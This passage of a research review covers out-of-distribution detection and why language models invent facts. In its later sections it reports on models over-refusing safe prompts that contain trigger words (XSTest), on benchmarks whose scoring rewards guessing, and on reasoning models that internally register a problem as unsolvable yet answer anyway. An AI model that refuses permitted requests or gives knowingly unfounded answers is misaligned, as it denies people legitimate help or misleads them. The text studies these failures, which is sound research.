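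Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that unlimited flexibility doesn't help either. Suppose the familiar source produces a million particular values and the algorithm has seen a thousand of them. A new value could be one of the other 999,000, or it could be unfamiliar. If the familiar and unfamiliar sources don't overlap, there is a correct answer, but the algorithm can't determine it from the examples. They proved that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of sources. This bound is 25 percent when half the inputs are unfamiliar. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a family of limited flexibility contains a perfect classifier.

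Stronger assumptions do make it learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri give a rule for each of these cases:

| Assumption | Rule |
|---|---|
| The sources are more than a known distance τ apart | Accept everything within τ of a training example |
| No overlap, and the unfamiliar density changes smoothly | Accept small balls around the training examples |
| No overlap, and the familiar density changes smoothly | Accept regions where the estimated familiar density is high enough |
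| No overlap, and the familiar data have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | Accept everything between the training examples |

The first rule justifies drawing balls around training examples, as Bendale and Boult did, but it derives the radius from the gap instead of setting it arbitrarily. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar data lie within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any required accuracy. But the number of balls needed to cover that region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may require far more pictures than anyone has. For the last rule, no fixed number of examples is enough in two or more dimensions, because nearly all the data may lie close to the region's edge.

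Fang and colleagues also prove that a large enough network can learn detection without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 pictures. An algorithm could meet the theorem's standard for learning by accepting only pictures it had already seen, once it had seen nearly all those that ever occur, so the theorem has little bearing on training sets of ordinary size.

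Another of their conditions requires that a perfect classifier be available and that an even mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data cover a known space without very sparse or very dense areas. Any part of the space without familiar data must then contain unfamiliar data. The condition therefore makes detection learnable by supplying much the same information as a reference distribution.

Fang and colleagues conclude that no detection algorithm will work everywhere. They leave open when detection is feasible for unfamiliar inputs close to the known categories, where overlap is most likely. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

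### Cartoon cats and foggy streets

All these results assume that new familiar inputs come from the same source as the training examples. In use, they often don't. A detector trained on clear photographs may reject a cartoon cat or a foggy street, although a classifier should ideally recognise both. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Outlier Exposure and found that it detected most collections of unknown objects better, but its accuracy on known objects in altered pictures fell by over 10 percent.

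Test-time adaptation takes the opposite approach and adjusts a network to the inputs it receives in use, without labels. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested whether such methods can also reject unknown categories. They distorted CIFAR-10 pictures in 15 ways, such as noise and fog, and mixed them with an equal number of similarly distorted pictures of house numbers. A simple method, Tent, makes the network more confident about every input. UniEnt+ does this only for inputs that seem familiar and makes the network less confident about the rest.

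The table compares two thresholds. One maximises accuracy on known objects, which leaves the rejection rate near zero. The other maximises the average of that accuracy and the share of unknown inputs rejected.

| Method | Known objects right, first threshold | Known objects right, balanced threshold | Unknown inputs rejected, balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.2% | 59.8% |
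| SoTTA | 86.2% | 73.0% | 44.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5% | 64.9% | 90.1% |

UniEnt+ rejected nine in ten images of house numbers but lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on known objects. Tent lowered the AUROC from 0.78 without adaptation to 0.70, as expected of a method that raises confidence in everything. Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each category raised Tent's AUROC to 0.83 with almost no loss of accuracy, so part of the conflict comes from the output layer.

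The results were much worse on ImageNet. Without adaptation, a ResNet-50 recognised 18.2 percent of heavily distorted known objects, and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.44, worse than guessing. OSTTA raised the accuracy to 38.3 percent, but the AUROC was still only 0.43. The unknown pictures came from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a similar network was confidently wrong about them, so this is a severe test. A vision transformer with another method, SAR, reached an accuracy of 53.7 percent and an AUROC of 0.69.

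Li and Shelhamer also tested the methods on cartoons, paintings, sculptures and toys of known objects. Most methods recognised around 40 percent of them and had an AUROC near or below 0.5, so a cartoon of a known object received about the same unfamiliarity score as a photograph of an unknown one. The exception was SoTTA, which had an AUROC of 0.78 with a similar accuracy of 38.8 percent, but its accuracy on the distorted ImageNet pictures was only 3.9 percent.

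### A fact about the data or a choice by the user

Researchers disagree about whether a true edge of the familiar exists. If the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, as the estimation-error explanation assumes, every input belongs to one or the other, and the remaining problem is to determine which. Le Lan and Dinh call anomalies ill-defined and arguably subjective, and want designers to state their assumptions openly. Li and colleagues want designers to decide whether they need a system to detect a change in its inputs or to keep working despite it.

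The foggy street example supports the second view. A driving system should recognise a pedestrian in the fog, while a monitor that checks cameras for faults should flag the same picture. Both systems could be trained on the same clear photographs, so those photographs cannot determine whether the foggy picture should be recognised or flagged.

Where the edge is drawn matters little if no input ever falls between the familiar and the unfamiliar ones, because every edge in that gap gives the same answers. The data are then nearly enough to settle the choice. A photograph of a dog breed missing from the training data has no such gap around it. Whether to accept it depends on the task, since a system that names breeds should reject it and one that tells dogs from cats should accept it.

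## Language models: recognised names and confident invention

A language model also needs a boundary between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories, so it can always write "I don't know", which a cat-and-dog classifier cannot. But it often invents an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

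One possible reason language models invent dates is that their category "something I know about" is over-broad, so a familiar name is enough to place a question in it. Another is that training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance. Both causes produce the same errors, but they need different remedies.

### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a question. They trained a second network that is easier to interpret to imitate the model's inner layers. They call its 30 million units "features", a narrower use of the word than for image classifiers, since each unit often represents a single concept. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and tested the result by changing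 those features in the original model.

One question was about which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model does not recognise his name. Outside the chat format, it continued the sentence with "pickleball". In the chat format, it produced an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to any chat question activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, increase the group's activation.

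When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball".

The default failed when the question was about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Asked for one of Karpathy's papers, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features:

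| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" raised | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" lowered | Sometimes a word like "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" raised | No refusal |
| Batson's paper | "Known answer" raised | An invented paper |
| Karpathy's paper | "Known answer" lowered | Eventually a refusal |

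Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains such errors as cases where the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different, because the model did link Karpathy to deep learning, which made its guess plausible, but it lacked the particular fact. Recognition depends on the name, even when the question asks for a fact the model lacks, so the "known" region includes many questions that the model cannot answer.

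The third row of the table does not fit the account, and most of the changes had to be very large compared with the features' ordinary values. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from the successes.

### Known and unknown entities in open models

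In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar signals in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

To read the inner layers, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a latent. They scored every latent at the last token of the entity's name:

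score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

The "known entity" latent is the one with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so it has to work for all four. Reversing the subtraction in that score gives the "unknown entity" latent. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". Unknown latents were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

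Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model by adding a large multiple of a latent's pattern to its inner values. Adding the unknown latent made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that latent's pattern from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known latent reduced them only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

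The dictionary came from the model before chat training, so chat training appears to have reused an existing signal. Steering with the unknown latent also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the network, which use that attention to retrieve facts about it. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extended the tests beyond English. When asked about the Eiffel Tower in Arabic, the model placed it in Dubai, and steering worked on this wrong answer too, so the signal does not indicate whether the stored fact is true.

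### Whether the models use these signals

Strong enough steering can change a network's output through routes it does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated the Gemma 2 2B experiments using latent values that occur on ordinary questions. They also reproduced the original results. The known and unknown latents separated the two kinds of entity with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, and strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent.

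They then set the unknown latent at the name's last token to a high but natural value, near the top 5 percent of its usual values. Refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting the latent to the value that steering produces, which is higher than any seen on ordinary inputs, raised refusals by 12 points.

Another test used entities with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Using the common name made answers 11.2 points more accurate than using the rare one. Copying the model's whole inner state at the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

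Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Besides the latents, they tested a broader direction, the difference between the average inner states for the two groups. The table gives the share of the natural difference in refusals that each swap accounted for:

| Signal | Copied into known questions | Replaced in unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown latent | 12% | 7% |
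| Gemma 2 2B, known latent | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, broader direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broader direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the single latents was clearly different from zero. In Llama, the broader direction was nearly enough to produce refusals, but replacing it hardly reduced them, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. These tests weaken the claim that two particular latents control refusal, but not the claim that the models contain some signal of recognition. Che and Li did not test Claude, but the same objection may also apply to the strong interventions used on it.

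*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction inside the model perfectly separated invented places, such as "Norlandia", from real ones, but it lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal instead of raising them. When asked for Norlandia's capital, the model began to copy the name "Norlandia" with about 99 percent probability, and removing the direction made practically no difference.

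*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features for a marker of invented answers and found none, although it found features for the wording of refusals. This would make sense if the model produces invented answers the same way as ordinary ones unless something stops it. But the features came from the model before chat training, so the search could have missed a marker.

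### Recognition without the facts

A model can recognise a name long before it has reliable facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on well-known, obscure and invented entities. Even in the smallest, the inner values separated well-known names from invented ones about as well as the test could measure. Factual accuracy depended much more on size:

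| Parameters | Fully correct answers about 42 well-known athletes | Key facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's activations registered the athletes' names, yet none of its answers was fully correct. This shows that a model can recognise a name without having the knowledge to answer correctly, but not that recognition caused the wrong answers.

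In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists hallucinated less often when the wrong one was more famous. If models were merely drawn to familiar names, they should have hallucinated more often in these cases. One possible reason for the result is that training text contains more facts about famous people, which help models rule them out.

### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

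After learning from a large body of text, a model usually goes through fine-tuning, further training on examples of good answers or on rewards. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that this stage largely determines what a model does when it lacks a fact. If a fine-tuning example asks for something the model never learned, the model cannot work out the answer from the question. It can still reduce its training loss with a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that does best across all such examples:

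P_unf = the P that minimises Σ loss(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target answer or reward for unfamiliar example i. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model defaults to the same guess when it later receives an unfamiliar question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread, and the second model's moved towards B and C.

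The next experiment used trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it gave that answer did not depend on familiarity.

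The pattern resembles the drift towards a constant answer in ordinary networks, except that the constant answer comes from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples rather than the whole training set. The model still has to distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones to fall back on this answer, but fine-tuning determines whether the answer is an invented fact or "I don't know".

Rewards have the same effect. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so if a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, guessing scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but learned to decline when declining lost no points.

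### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that some invention is to be expected even before fine-tuning. They turn a language model into a classifier of statements, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

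The misclassification rate applies to an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts with their actual share of the text.

A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text provides no clue to the date, the classifier can do little better than guess, and its misclassification rate is near one half. The bound is then close to 1 − δ. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound only because that sentence is rare in real text, so the model's δ is close to 1.

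The same reasoning lets us estimate the rate of invention from the training text alone. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays. Here the model treats too wide a set of statements as valid, because no pattern lets it exclude the false ones.

The second part of the argument is that many tests reward guessing. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 3 right. If only right answers count, the second wins by 73 to 70 despite giving 27 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains made-up information.

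They propose that tests state a confidence target t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give zero for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, each error costs a point, and the guesser's score falls to 46 while the other model keeps its 70. The reward that taught Llama 2 to decline follows the same rule with t = 0.6.

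The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that benchmarks lead models to keep inventing answers also depends on how developers respond to those benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues support the claim with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment. The reward experiment with Llama 2 is more direct evidence that scoring changes behaviour, though only in one small model.

### Models that detect unfamiliar names but never decline

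Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, provides a way to tell the two causes apart. The study covered Polish people and cities of varying popularity, along with invented names. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's inner values, tried to separate real names from invented ones before the model had written anything. The study also counted how often each model declined to answer:

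| Model | Probe's AUROC | Declined, real names | Declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 44% | 62% |
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0% | 0% |

Part of the probe's success may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.786. Even so, the last three models never declined, although they contained usable information about which names were invented. Qwen3-14B answered most questions correctly for only 7 of 240 real entities. Narrowing its recognition would not help unless it also learned to decline. Claude's error about Karpathy is the opposite case, since Claude does decline when it does not recognise a name.

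Gemma-4's refusals depended on the subject of the question as well as on familiarity. It declined to answer between 52 and 64 percent of questions about real people but only 3 percent of those about cities, which suggests that it had learned to decline biographical questions more often. When it did answer, it was wrong about 90 percent of the time.

Similar gaps occur with unsolvable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, register internally that a problem is unsolvable but still do not state this in their answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including ones with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better. Training for reasoning reduced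 abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training targets. The reduction fits the incentive account if the training rewarded only correct final answers.

These figures do not describe the strongest models of late 2026. AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the Polish study used small and medium-sized open models on deliberately obscure subjects.

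### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model's category for harmful requests can also be too broad. The model then refuses a question about killing a frozen computer program because "kill" also appears in requests about violence. *XSTest* (2023) measures this with 250 safe prompts of ten types, with many of the prompts containing similar words. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

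Llama 2 refused many of the safe prompts. Removing the standard instructions its developers placed before each conversation reduced the problem but did not come close to eliminating it. Adding instructions to be careful made another model safer on the unsafe prompts but caused new refusals of safe ones. *XSTest* attributes the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words.

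A refusal can depend on a combination of words. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, which produces a toxic gas, but would write one for either product alone.

Refusals for lack of knowledge involve the same trade-off, and newer figures exist for them. In Brzezinka's tests, Gemma-4-12B declined 24 percent of questions about well-known athletes. Brzezinka then pushed its inner values along a "familiar" direction, computed from the difference between known and unfamiliar athletes:

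| Athletes | Declined, unchanged | Pushed towards "familiar" | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The push towards "familiar" removed every unnecessary refusal, but the model also wrote fluent biographies of athletes who do not exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced garbled text and no refusals, so the effect depends on the direction. As in the Gemma 2 experiments, this does not prove that the model relies on that direction without intervention.

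### Which classifier methods carry over

A familiarity score with a threshold works for language models much as it does for images. The probe provides such a score, which can be used to decide whether to send a question to a search engine before the model writes anything. The closest equivalent of softmax confidence is how sharply the model favours one first token. This measure did much worse than the probe, with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.65 for separating real names from invented ones.

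However, a familiar name does not guarantee a correct answer. The most consistent predictor of errors in Brzezinka's tests was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.81 on all four models. It requires five answers per question and can miss an error that the model repeats every time.

Training a language model to say "I don't know" serves the same purpose as Outlier Exposure, which teaches image classifiers to have low confidence on unrelated pictures. A picture of a bird is an outlier for every cat-and-dog classifier, but whether a trivia question is unfamiliar depends on the model. Kang and colleagues therefore had to sample 12 answers to each question from the model before they could choose the right training target.

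Other ideas do not carry over as well to language models. The proof that confidence grows along a ray has no direct counterpart in text, because a question cannot be multiplied by ten. Softmax assigns probabilities to possible next tokens rather than possible facts, so a model may spread probability over several wordings of the same correct answer. Distance between questions is also a poor guide, because "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" and a question about one of Jordan's lesser-known games share the familiar name but need different facts.

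A language model can also do more than accept or reject an input. If it has only approximate information about a person's birthday, it can answer "sometime in autumn" without inventing a date.
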